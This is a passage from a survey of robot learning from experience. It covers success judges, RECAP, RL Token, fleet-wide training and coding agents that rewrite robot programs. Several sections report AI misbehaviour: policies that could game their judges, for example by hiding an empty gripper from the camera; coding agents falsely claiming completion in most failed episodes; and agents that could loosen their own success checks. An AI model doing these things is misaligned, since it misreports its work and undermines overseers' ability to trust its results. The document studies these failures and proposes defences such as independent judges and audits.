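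Physical robots have similar opportunities to earn false rewards, because their movements affect the sensor readings used to judge them. An arm could block the camera's view of an empty gripper, or press an object against the table until the force reading resembles a firm hold. Wan and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for a judge that supplies rewards than for one that filters a fixed set of recordings. A low average error may be enough for filtering, but a judge that supplies rewards must also have no region of wrong scores that training can find, however rare those situations are in ordinary attempts.

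Documented cases of reward hacking on physical robots are scarce. Wan and colleagues, whose search ended in early July 2026, found that developers report how well their own reward models resist hacking, but that no shared benchmark exists. They also found no measurement of how long a robot policy can train against a learned judge before the judge's score stops reflecting performance on the task. Their evidence comes mainly from studies of language models. In one, a weak judge's scores showed gains that independent judges did not confirm, and the gap widened as training continued.

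Few cases may be known only because few people have looked for them. The poor results with Gemini's rewards are also inconclusive, because rewards that were merely inaccurate could have impaired learning too.

### Why a failure label does not name its cause

Even a correct judgment of success or failure may not help the robot find the right fix. A failed grasp scores 0 whether the robot estimated the cup's position wrongly (a *pose error*) or let the cup slip. But a pose error may require recalibrating the camera, while a slip may require a firmer grip or new fingertips.

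If a gripper's fingers close on nothing because the robot misjudged a cup's pose, its sensors record the fingers meeting without the force of a grasp. If the cup slips, they record the force rising as the fingers close and falling during the lift. Suppose pose errors and slips are equally common, and the gripper registers contact in 90% of slips and 20% of pose errors. The probability that a failed attempt with contact was a slip is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Part of the remaining uncertainty is real ambiguity, because a pose error can leave the grip off-centre and so cause a slip.

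A vision-language model can offer an explanation in words, but Navasardyan and colleagues point out that any explanation of a failure includes a judgement that the attempt failed, and current models often get that judgement wrong. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but according to Gemma's output, the apple was clearly visible inside it.

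A visible failure may also come long after the mistake that caused it. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that record the result of each step of a robot's program, or compare failed attempts with successful ones, to narrow down the possible causes. These comparisons produce hypotheses, which the robot still has to test.

ReTrace, a system that Luo and colleagues review, uses a model to trace a physical arm's late failure back to an earlier decision. The model tries one correction per attempt and saves the corrections that the results support as written advice. With this advice, a different model's success rate rose from 0% to 80% at inserting a plug and from 0% to 100% at pouring balls, in ten trials each. The advice was clearly useful, but a correction can work even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. If the arm already succeeds half the time, a useless correction tested once will appear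 to work half the time.

### Better evidence and separate judges

Adding cameras helps only if the judge combines their views correctly. In one FailBench recording, grapes appeared from one camera to be between the gripper's fingers, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". The assembly recordings also had three views, one of them from the robot's wrist, but no judge scored above 0.60 on them in the main comparison.

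Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini mark the region of the picture that would show whether the attempt succeeded, then judge a version cropped to that region. This raised its balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. The vote scored only 0.55 on assembly tasks.

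Force sensing addresses the weakness more directly, because it measures contact. FailBench did not test whether it helps. The judges received only images and instructions, although four of the datasets include force or sound recordings. The high agreement on grasps in RUIBench is encouraging, but those checks combined robot state with camera measurements, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

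People can audit a sample of an automatic judge's verdicts. If a person rechecks 100 randomly chosen accepted attempts and finds 10 failures, the true share of failures among the accepted attempts is probably between about 5% and 18%. The audit should also cover rejected attempts, to find successes that the judge marked as failures. It should be repeated because training changes the attempts the policy makes. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors on attempts from both the first and the last version of the policy.

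Separating the judge from the agent that acts can help even if both use the same model. In RUIBench, two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, operated robots and decided when they had finished. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that reviewed the episodes afterwards could often see the failures, and for Codex that judge used the same underlying model. In a further test, telling the agent which of its actions had failed reduced false claims of completion from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed episodes. Automatic retries reduced them to 75.0% but did not raise task success.

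Wan and colleagues propose detecting reward hacking by scoring the policy before and after training, both with the judge that supplied the reward and with a panel of judges not used in training. They then divide the gain in the panel's scores by the gain in the training judge's scores. If the policy's success rate rises from 20% to 80% according to the training judge but from 20% to 35% according to the panel, the ratio is 15/60, or 0.25, so only a quarter of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's scores.

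Such a panel offers little protection if its members all make the same mistakes. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues set aside two judges that almost always answered "failure", and all eleven remaining judges misjudged the same 59 attempts. A panel for contact tasks therefore needs some members that use other evidence, such as force readings or a person's inspection of the object.

Independence matters even more if the robot can revise its own judge. Zhou and colleagues warn that a judge that approves changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without becoming more accurate, so they leave approval to a protected evaluator, a test that the improving system cannot read, train on or change. Luo and colleagues test whether a revised judge helps by comparing matched robots trained with the old and new judges, scoring both with a separate, fixed check.

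## How experience changes the robot's policy

A verdict on a robot's attempt is useful only if training can turn that verdict into better movements. The simplest method is to copy the successful attempts, but this discards the failures, and Mirchandani and colleagues found that its gains soon level off. It also copies the clumsy parts of successful attempts. For example, a robot making espresso may grip the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle and then struggle to fit it into the machine. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses this case in *π*0.6* (2025), its announcement of a new training method, to explain *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome. Here, the robot gets stuck during the insertion because of its earlier grip.

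### From one label to a score for every action

In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies") to train a large vision-language-action model (VLA) to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. RECAP alternates between collecting attempts on the robots and retraining on everything collected so far. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and the training software uses that one label to score every action in the attempt.

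The label determines a reward for each step. Every step earns −1, a successful ending adds no further penalty, and a failed ending adds a large one. At any point in a successful attempt, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues divide these totals by the task's maximum length so that they lie between −1 and 0 whatever the task's length.

They then train a value function to predict this total from the robot's observations and the instruction. The network outputs a probability for each of 201 bins covering the range of possible totals. Suppose it gives 80% to the bin at −0.2, which means success fairly soon, and 20% to the bin at −1, which means failure. The predicted value is the weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.36.

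During training, the software compares these predictions with how each recorded attempt ended. QT-Opt instead moved each prediction towards the network's own estimate for the next situation. Amin and colleagues accept that QT-Opt's approach could give a better value function, but they found theirs simple and very reliable.

An action's *advantage* measures how much better things went than the value function had predicted. If the robot observes *o* before an action and *o*′ after *n* further steps, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ in between, the advantage is

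*A* = *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ + *V*(*o*′) − *V*(*o*).

In training on a particular task, Amin and colleagues use *n* = 50, which is one second of movement for their robots.

In a small example with *n* = 5 and values measured in steps, the value function predicts 40 more steps as the gripper reaches the portafilter, so *V*(*o*) = −40. Five steps later the robot has a good grip, and the prediction is 30 more steps. The advantage is −5 − 30 + 40 = +5, because the grasp put the robot five steps ahead of the prediction. If the gripper had closed at a bad angle and the prediction had risen to 50 steps, the advantage would have been −5 − 50 + 40 = −15. The bad grasp gets a low score even if the robot later recovers and makes the coffee.

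RECAP converts each action's advantage score into a yes-or-no label, using a threshold set for each task. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, actions with advantages of +5 and +1 would count as improvements, while those with 0, −2 and −15 would not. In most tasks, about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as improvements. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, only about 10% of the data does.

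The policy receives this label as extra text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It trains by ordinary imitation on all the data, good and bad, and so learns which actions go with each label. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of movement that previously went better than expected. The robot no longer needs the value function at this stage.

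Movements that a person makes while correcting the robot always count as improvements, whatever the value function predicts. In a later version of the paper, for the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this rule has limits, because experts do not always choose the best movement and taking over can disrupt an attempt.

Each round of training restarts the policy and the value function from their pretrained weights, which helps keep them from drifting over several rounds. A round used about 200 hours of computing on average on an H100, a data-centre processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

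### Why RECAP avoids policy gradients

Many reinforcement learning methods use a *policy gradient*, which changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and other actions less likely. PPO, a widely used method of this kind, compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one.

This is difficult with *flow matching*, the technique that many VLAs use to generate movements. A flow-matching model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a movement. It can represent several ways of doing a task without averaging them, but calculating the exact probability it assigns to a given movement is impractical, so PPO has to use an approximation.

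RECAP does not need this probability. Its policy learns from recorded movements in the same way as in imitation learning, with the label as one more input. Bayes' rule explains why this should still improve the robot. Let π(*a* | *o*) be the probability of action *a* in situation *o* in the recorded data, and let *I* mean that an action counts as an improvement. Then

π(*a* | *I*, *o*) = π(*a* | *o*) × P(*I* | *a*, *o*) / P(*I* | *o*).

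Suppose 30% of the recorded grasps are straight and 70% are crooked. If 80% of the straight grasps and 10% of the crooked ones count as improvements, then improvements make up 24% + 7% = 31% of all grasps. A policy that has learned these proportions chooses a straight grasp 24/31, or 77%, of the time when it receives the positive label.

Under the formula, the label cannot make straight grasps more likely if the data contain none, because their probability starts at zero. RECAP relies on random variation in the policy's movements and on human corrections to supply new behaviour. Amin and colleagues describe this form of exploration as naive.

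Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the same network can act with or without it. The software can also strengthen the label's effect by exaggerating the difference between the network's outputs in the two cases. Amin and colleagues do this sparingly, because too much exaggeration can make the robot's movements overly aggressive.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two alternatives on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same recorded data. The alternatives were a version of PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which copies all the actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. Both completed far fewer folds per hour than RECAP. The weighted method succeeded reasonably often but was slow, and PPO stayed stable only when each update could change the policy very little. The researchers note that the alternatives benefited from good data gathered while running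 RECAP. However, PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, so a fixed set of older attempts is a hard test for it.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues mainly compare the final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. They measure the success rate and the *throughput*, the number of successes per hour.

| Task (time limit) | Attempts collected on the robots | Throughput | Reliability |
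|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts (200 seconds) | 300 in each of two rounds, none corrected | Rose by 50% over two rounds | Success above 90% after one round |
| Fold diverse laundry (500 seconds) | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso (200 seconds) | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success above 90% |
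| Assemble, label and stack a box (600 seconds) | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Fell in the first round, doubled in the second | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

In every row, the robot practised and was tested on the same task in the same setting, with a separate copy of the policy for each task. For laundry, the robot practised on 11 types of item, but the measured results are for button-up shirts, one of the hardest. The results therefore show improvement on tasks the robot had practised, but not whether practice at one task helps with another.

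Longer runs give some evidence of reliability. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar items in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These were demonstrations, with no comparison to the earlier policy in the same home.

The company's announcement describes the espresso result more favourably than the paper does. According to Physical Intelligence, experience on the robot more than doubled the success rate. But if failures roughly halved and the final success rate was above 90%, the robot must already have succeeded about 80% of the time, so the rate could not have doubled. The announcement may be comparing against a different starting point.

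A narrower experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, again on the task it had practised. The paper presents this as learning without human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result is good evidence that RECAP can remove a specific mistake, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human corrections.

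The robot's own attempts added something to human teaching, since a policy trained without them performed worse on T-shirts and shorts. Human corrections work well for obvious mistakes, but Amin and colleagues found that people struggle to correct a robot that is already nearly as fast as they are.

People still do much of the work. They label the outcome of each attempt against several quality criteria, step in when the robot makes a mistake, and reset the scene. A wrong label can skew the value function's estimates for every action in the attempt, so the detector errors described earlier would matter too if software did the labeling.

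### Training a small network instead

Retraining a whole VLA takes a lot of computation and many attempts. Some methods instead train a much smaller network, which can learn from less data.

HIL-SERL, a method from 2024, starts with a few demonstrations and trains a small policy and a value function while the robot practises. It stores human corrections in the same dataset as the robot's own attempts, so a correction can affect the robot's behaviour within the session. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) reports that methods of this kind can learn tasks that depend on contact within hours of robot time. But the small policy learns one task almost from scratch and lacks the broad skills of a VLA.

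RL Token combines a small network with a VLA. Xu and colleagues first adapt the VLA using 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. They then train an encoder to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A second network has to reconstruct the original representation from the token, which forces the encoder to keep the useful information. The VLA and the encoder then stay fixed.

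During practice, only two small networks learn. The *actor* receives the token, the state of the arm and the movement that the VLA proposes, and outputs a revised movement. The *critic* is a value function that predicts how likely the movement is to lead to success. Training adjusts the actor to minimise

−*Q*(*x*, *a*) + β‖*a* − *ã*‖²,

where *x* is the current situation, *a* the revised movement, *Q* the critic's prediction, and *ã* the VLA's proposal. The second term penalises large departures from the proposal, and β sets the size of the penalty.

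Suppose β is 0.05 for movements in millimetres, and a 2-millimetre correction would raise the critic's prediction from 0.3 to 0.6. The penalty is 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, which is less than the gain of 0.3, so the correction is worth making. If the same gain required a 3-millimetre correction, the penalty would be 0.45, which is more than the gain, so it would be better to keep the VLA's proposal. The proposal is hidden from the actor half the time during training to stop the actor from just copying it.

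Xu and colleagues tested this on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The small network controlled only the hardest part of each task, usually 5 to 20 seconds long, and the VLA controlled the rest. The robot collected between 15 minutes and 5 hours of practice data per task, not counting resets and other overhead. On the difficult part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Each task was the same in training and testing, apart from small variations in the starting position.

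The robot also improved on the whole screw and zip-tie tasks, although its success rate was lower than on the hard part alone because earlier steps could go wrong. On the Ethernet task, the robot became faster than the VLA alone after 5 minutes of data on the hard part, or about 40 minutes of total experiment time. By the end, half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. Through practice, the robot also learned to press and wiggle the connector into place when the connector caught, a technique that did not appear in the demonstrations.

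PLD, short for Probe-Learn-Distill, also keeps the VLA fixed during practice. It trains a small *residual policy*, which adds a correction to each command from the VLA. If the VLA commands a movement of 10 millimetres and the residual policy adds −2 millimetres, the arm moves 8. Developers can then *distil* the result into the VLA by training it to imitate the corrected behaviour, after which the robot no longer needs the residual policy.

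Xu and colleagues compared these methods on the Ethernet task with equal amounts of data. HIL-SERL and PLD failed to learn it effectively. Both choose one command at a time, at 50 commands per second, so a 10-second insertion involves 500 decisions and only one reward at the end. RL Token chooses 10 commands at once, so the same insertion involves only 50 decisions. When Xu and colleagues made RL Token choose single commands, it could not reliably match the original VLA either.

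This does not mean that HIL-SERL and PLD generally fail. Unlike the Ethernet test, the original HIL-SERL system sent only 10 commands per second and limited where the arm could move, both of which make learning easier.

| Method | What training changes | Robot time for each task |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The whole VLA | 600 to 1,920 attempts, or about 33 to 320 hours if each one lasts as long as the test allows |
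| HIL-SERL | A small policy and value function, trained almost from scratch | Hours |
| RL Token | A small actor and critic beside a fixed VLA | 15 minutes to 5 hours, plus 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations |
| PLD | A small residual policy, then the VLA if developers distil the result | The same amount of practice data as RL Token in the Ethernet test |

RECAP also started from demonstrations of each task. Its tasks take minutes, whereas RL Token practised only a few difficult seconds, so the difference in robot time partly reflects how much behaviour each method had to improve. RL Token also needs an operator during practice to decide when the small network should take control, label the outcome, and sometimes take over. Xu and colleagues suggest that the VLA could later learn when to hand control to the small network.

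### One policy for a whole fleet

If several robots do similar work, each can learn from the others' attempts. *SOP* (2026) describes such a system, which the Chinese robot maker AgiBot presented in January. Each robot records an attempt, including any human correction, and uploads it when the attempt ends. A central computer trains one shared VLA on the new recordings and a fixed store of older demonstrations. It then sends the new weights to all the robots, which usually takes seconds to tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new weights between attempts, so no recording mixes two versions of the policy.

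SOP gives every task an equal share of the training, so that a common task does not crowd out a rare one. Within each task, it draws more heavily on new recordings if the policy currently predicts them poorly. If *L* is the average recent training error on new recordings and *M* the average on older ones, the share of new recordings is

*e*^(α*L*) / (*e*^(α*L*) + *e*^*M*),

where α is a number above 1 that favours new data. With *L* = 0.5, *M* = 0.3 and α = 2, new recordings make up about 67% of the training examples for that task. The system keeps this share between 20% and 80%.

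The central computer can use different training methods. *SOP* tested HG-DAgger, which learns from human takeovers, and RECAP. Both improved the policy within hours on cloth folding, box assembly and grocery restocking. With more robots, the policy reached a given level of performance faster, almost in proportion to their number. Robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. One shared policy learned all the tasks, but the tests covered only the kinds of task used in training.

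*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which AgiBot presented in April, adds a new training method to this system. Wang, Li and colleagues consider RECAP slow because it gathers a full batch of attempts before each update. They also want to make fuller use of a value function. RECAP shows the policy which recorded movements were better, but a critic can also indicate how to improve a movement.

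The critic learns from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. To judge a situation, the system considers the range of values among the actions recorded there. If three actions have values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, their average is 0.47, but the robot could choose the action with a value of 0.9. Wang and colleagues therefore have the system learn the whole distribution of values and use a point in it, rather than the average, as the training target. This helps keep rare successes from being lost in the average, although a success due largely to luck could make a situation look better than it is.

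The policy then moves towards actions with high values while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The target probability of an action is proportional to

π(*a* | *s*) × *e*^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ),

where π is the original policy, *Q* the critic's prediction in situation *s*, and λ controls how strongly the prediction counts. Suppose the original policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with predicted values of 0.8 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the better action's share rises from 50% to 88%.

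Applying this to a flow-matching model normally requires tracing the critic's signal back through every step in turning random numbers into a movement, which is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues use adjoint matching, which converts the signal into a separate training target for each step. Like RECAP, this method avoids calculating the probability of a movement.

*Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT's account of its own work, describes a system that uses older data, including demonstrations, earlier attempts and exploratory recordings made around known failures. The robots then practise, and the system learns from their successes, failures and partial progress, and from human corrections.

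Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, cocktails and fruit juice. Its success rate averaged 95% and improved most on tasks lasting 3 to 5 minutes. The tests again used the eight training tasks, so the average does not show how well the policy handles tasks it never practised. Training typically took a few hours. If that means elapsed time, even three hours with 16 robots is 48 robot-hours.

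*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to up to 96 robots without additional expert demonstrations. In its experiments, the collection time per robot stays fixed as the fleet grows. Larger fleets therefore supply both more data and more variety, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of one from the benefit of the other.

### How one robot's error could reach the others

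Robots that share experience also share mistakes. Suppose a fleet has 16 robots, and one has a faulty success detector that accepts every attempt. The other 15 have perfect detectors, and each robot makes 100 attempts. If the robots succeed 60% of the time, 40 of the 1,000 attempts marked as successes in the shared store will be failures, or 4%. If they succeed 10% of the time, 90 of 250 will be failures, or 36%.

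The central computer would then train on these false successes and send the new weights to every robot. The robots would use the altered policy in their next attempts, and recordings of those attempts would also enter the shared store. Comparing the robots might not reveal the problem, because they all use the same weights. Older demonstrations in the training mix would dilute the bad data but not remove it.

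RECAP's slower rounds give people more time to notice that a policy has gotten worse. In box assembly, its first round reduced throughput and its second raised it. In a system like SOP, a similar decline could reach the whole fleet in less than a minute.

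## Improvement through rewritten programs, stored skills and coding agents

A robot can also improve while its policy's weights stay frozen, by storing what it learns in the harness. Recent systems do this with a *coding agent*, a language model that can open files, write and run programs, and read the results. People can read the agent's edits line by line, which they cannot do with a change spread over billions of weights.

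### From a failed attempt to an edited program

In a simulated example from *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a mobile robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It located the radio but never got near enough to grasp it. ASPIRE records every call that the robot's program makes to a vision, planning or movement function, along with the result and the camera images from just before and after. From this record, the agent could tell that the vision had worked and that the route planner kept returning errors. The program was sending the robot to positions within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, too close for the planner to accept. The agent left the vision and grasping code alone and added a routine that tries other directions of approach. With the new program, the robot picked up the radio.

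Other systems follow much the same steps. The agent reads the record of a failure, guesses the cause, edits a program or a note in memory, runs the robot again, and keeps or drops the edit. A detailed record helps a great deal. On simulated tabletop tasks, ASPIRE succeeded 14% of the time in a basic version and 62% of the time with detailed records and retesting of repairs.

In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of feedback on four simulated tasks. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for each task and revised it five times. The researchers then tested the final programs on layouts the agent had not seen. When the agent was told little more than whether each attempt had succeeded, the final programs succeeded 15.3% of the time. When it also received video and a record of the joint movements, they succeeded 54.2% of the time, and the agent spent less time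 on the revisions. The exact gap is uncertain because each figure comes from only one revision session per task.

Sometimes the success check is wrong. While a physical arm was setting up a game of tic-tac-toe, PyRUA-REAL's software rejected a ring as 80.6 millimetres off target. The agent opened the camera image and found five red rings, where the software had counted four because two were touching. It rewrote the code that separates the rings and ran it on the same image, which gave an error of 5.7 millimetres, within the limit of 25. The agent corrected a real mistake without changing the limit, but an agent that can edit its own success check could also make it more lenient.

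In *RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a revised harness repeats the same training episodes and replaces the old one only if it scores higher. Many repetitions are easy to run in a simulator but harder on a physical robot, where luck can decide a comparison based on few attempts. If a robot succeeds half the time and an edit makes no difference, ten attempts with the edit will still beat ten without it in about 41% of cases. *RoboACE* (2026) tests each "Candidate" version in further independent runs before it can replace the "Stable" one.

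### How much a frozen policy can gain

RoboArchitect starts with a harness that only passes the policy's commands to the robot. Claude Opus 5 then studies recordings of the robot's attempts and revises the harness up to five times. It has written routines for lifting a jammed arm clear and for reaching in from the side when an obstacle blocks the way from above. It also designs the harness's memory, which has stored details such as the depth of a successful grasp.

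All of RoboArchitect's tests were simulated. Averaged over ten combinations of policy and benchmark, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in new scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. A single revision reached only 21.4% in new scenes, so much of the gain there came from repeating the cycle.

For two of the benchmarks, Wu and colleagues could compare the harness with fine-tuning, which means training the same policy further on data from the benchmark.

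| Simulated test | General policy alone | General policy with the evolved harness | Fine-tuned policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new scenes | 7.3% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2% | 72.5% | 32.1% |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new scenes | 0% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new tasks | 0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

The VLABench scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. The harness outperformed the fine-tuned policy in three of the four tests, but it could also use object detectors, depth maps and a program that proposes grasps, while the fine-tuned policy had no such tools. Where the frozen policy was useless, the coding model learned to stop using it and control the arm with its own code. The gains in those cases show what a coding model can do with good vision tools, but they are little evidence of hidden ability in the frozen policy.

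Gains were also smaller when the policy had already been trained on the benchmark. On RoboCasa-365, such a policy's success rate in new scenes went from 27.9% to 27.8%.

### Skills that carry over to other tasks

After fixing the radio task, ASPIRE stored a short note so that future agents could reuse the repair. These notes describe the signs of the failure, when the remedy applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. Before a note enters the skill library, a fresh agent must use it to reproduce the success on the original task. This check happens only once, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that notes can become outdated or misleading as the library grows.

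The library was built up on 90 simulated tasks and then tested on longer ones. The agent wrote one program for each new task, without a chance to debug it. These programs succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent, and the success rate rose as more tasks contributed to the library.

Average success on eight new tasks from a simulated benchmark was also higher with PyRUA-REAL's library (40.0%) than without it (21.3%). The success rate rose on five of the tasks and stayed the same on the other three.

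Simulated practice can save work on a physical robot too. Lu and colleagues gave an agent three skills that ASPIRE had learned with one type of simulated arm. The agent was programming a physical robot with two arms of another type and different control functions, so it still had to write and debug its own programs. The table measures the agent's work in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

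| Physical task | Successes without the skill | Successes with the skill | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

The savings are large, but the table gives only one token count per condition. Another debugging run might have found a solution earlier or later by chance.

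In a second physical test, GPT-6 Astra learned to turn a Rubik's Cube with the same pair of arms, writing down what it learned. It failed to solve the cube in its first episode, which lasted 51 minutes, and solved it in the next two. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3. Part of this speed-up may not reflect skill, because the averages include work that doesn't grow with the number of turns, such as reading the colours at the start. That work was spread over 3 completed turns in the first episode, 5 in the second and 25 in the third. A person gave initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes.

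ASPIRE's results also depend heavily on which language model it uses. On one set of simulated tasks, with everything else unchanged, the success rate ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. A robot of this kind can therefore improve without any experience of its own when its developers switch to a newer model.

Debugging also takes many attempts. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), ASPIRE runs its first program on 15 versions of a task and may replay each version three times. It can therefore make up to 60 attempts per task before starting a wider search for alternative programs. That many attempts are easy to run in a simulator but take a long time on a physical arm.

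### Practice on physical arms

PyRUA-REAL ran its main experiments on two physical Franka arms. Its researcher agent chooses an approach and sets the conditions for abandoning it, and its engineer agent writes code, runs the robot and diagnoses failures. The agents had access to the sensors and low-level controls, but had to work out the calibration and write the controllers for each task themselves.

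Seven of the eight tasks ended in a program that runs without calling a language model. The first success took about 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl and about 45 hours for Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In one failure with a towel, the gripper kept closing on air because the stored table height was 25 to 35 millimetres too high. The agent found the fault and changed the program to measure the table near the gripper, and on the next run the gripper caught the towel on its first descent.

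Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.1% over the eight physical tasks. This figure pools attempts made during development, with many versions of each program, so it does not measure how reliable any finished program is. It could be lower than the success rate of a final version that had fixed earlier faults, or higher than the rate the program would achieve on new layouts. Their simulated result, 84.4% on the RoboDojo benchmark, is also uncertain because the scores for the benchmark's five groups of tasks differ between the paper's text and its results table, and those in the table average 85.5%.

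Once the robot could stack five blocks, further revisions to its program cut the time to build and dismantle the tower from 285 to 156 seconds, and its success rate rose from 88.7% to 98.7%. In tic-tac-toe, most of the time saved came from one edit, which replaced a series of raised waypoints with a single movement of the joints. Some revisions made the robot less reliable, so a faster program still needed testing for reliability.

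For a time, a third agent reviewed every program before it could run on the robot, which slowed the trials. The median wait between one trial's result and the next trial was 16.9 minutes with the reviewer and 3.4 minutes without. In one task, threading disks onto a peg, the robot had no success in 45 hours with the reviewer. It threaded its first disk 2.8 hours into the grasping tests that followed without the reviewer. The later tests could build on the earlier work, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

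People contributed ideas as well as equipment. In one simulated task, success improved after a person suggested a vision model the agent had overlooked. Another person helped when an agent kept steering around a contact that did not exist.

A finished program runs faster than an agent that makes decisions during the task. The stacking program took about 3 minutes per cycle, while an agent that wrote code during the task took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of reasoning.

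After ten days, the agents still had no program that could do the eighth task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, on its own. All four recorded attempts with scripted programs failed. With GPT-6 Astra making decisions between movements, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts. RL Token's small network became faster than its VLA at an Ethernet task after about 40 minutes of experiment time. That robot started from demonstrations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some skills that rely on touch are easier to train than to program.

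### When editing programs is not enough

*AdaRSI* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to retrain the VLA. The coding agent first improves the harness. If a step still fails, the agent tries other instructions, starting positions and approaches. It treats the VLA itself as the limit only if none of these makes the step reliable.

It then collects successful examples of the step, from the VLA's own attempts or from a program written for the purpose, and uses them to train a temporary copy of the VLA. If the copy does better than the original at that step, the examples go into a pool for training a specialist VLA. The robot uses the specialist for the steps that needed it and the original for everything else, which limits the damage retraining can do to existing skills.

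In the physical tests, one VLA could not stack a medicine box that was turned by 90 degrees. The agent added code to rotate the wrist before the grasp and turn it back before release, which raised successes from 0 to 10 out of 10 with no retraining. With a small toy goblet, the best harness succeeded only 5 times out of 10, while a specialist trained on the agent's own demonstrations succeeded 8 times.

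On an AGIBOT humanoid, the VLA sometimes knocked over a cola bottle and could not pick it up again. The agent wrote a program that located the fallen bottle and moved the arm to it, used the program to record 20 demonstrations, and trained a specialist on them to pick the bottle up. Over 150 physical trials, the robot completed 82.0% of its tasks with a fixed sequence of instructions, 92.0% with the improved harness, and 94.7% after adding the specialist. The specialist added four successes, so most of the gain in these trials came from the harness.

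In simulation, retraining contributed more, but unevenly. On 16 unfamiliar household tasks with several steps, success was 4.6% for the VLA alone, 9.9% with the harness and 13.3% after retraining. The gain from retraining came entirely from one task, sorting bottles for recycling, which rose from 0% to 54%. Gains and losses on the other 15 tasks cancelled out. Washing fruit in a colander, for example, fell from 48% to 32%.

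Even the bottle result was only partly due to new weights, because the agent had also revised its procedure during the retraining round. With the revised procedure and the original VLA, the robot succeeded in 14 of 50 trials. Replacing the original VLA with the specialist raised this to 27.

A second benchmark gives better evidence for retraining. It changes familiar tasks, for example by moving the camera or delaying the robot's actions. Success rose from 29.3% to 51.7% in the 21 cases where the agent chose to use a specialist, and stayed at 47.1% in the other 26. It improved most with delayed actions, from 16.2% to 40.6%, perhaps because better instructions cannot correct the timing of a movement.

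Selective retraining also did better than retraining everything. When the agent targeted every handling step in the 16 household tasks, the success rate was 11.1%, and training took almost three times as much computing time as selective retraining.

The two kinds of improvement can also reinforce each other. In *RoboEvo²*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a coding agent repairs the harness, and the successful attempts that follow become training data for the policy. They moved a harness developed in simulation to a physical Unitree robot, where it collected the training demonstrations.

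### Agents that rewrite the training

AdaRSI's agent chooses when to train and on what data, while other agents can change the training method. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that getting better at grasping does not enable a policy to edit its own training script, so something else has to edit it.

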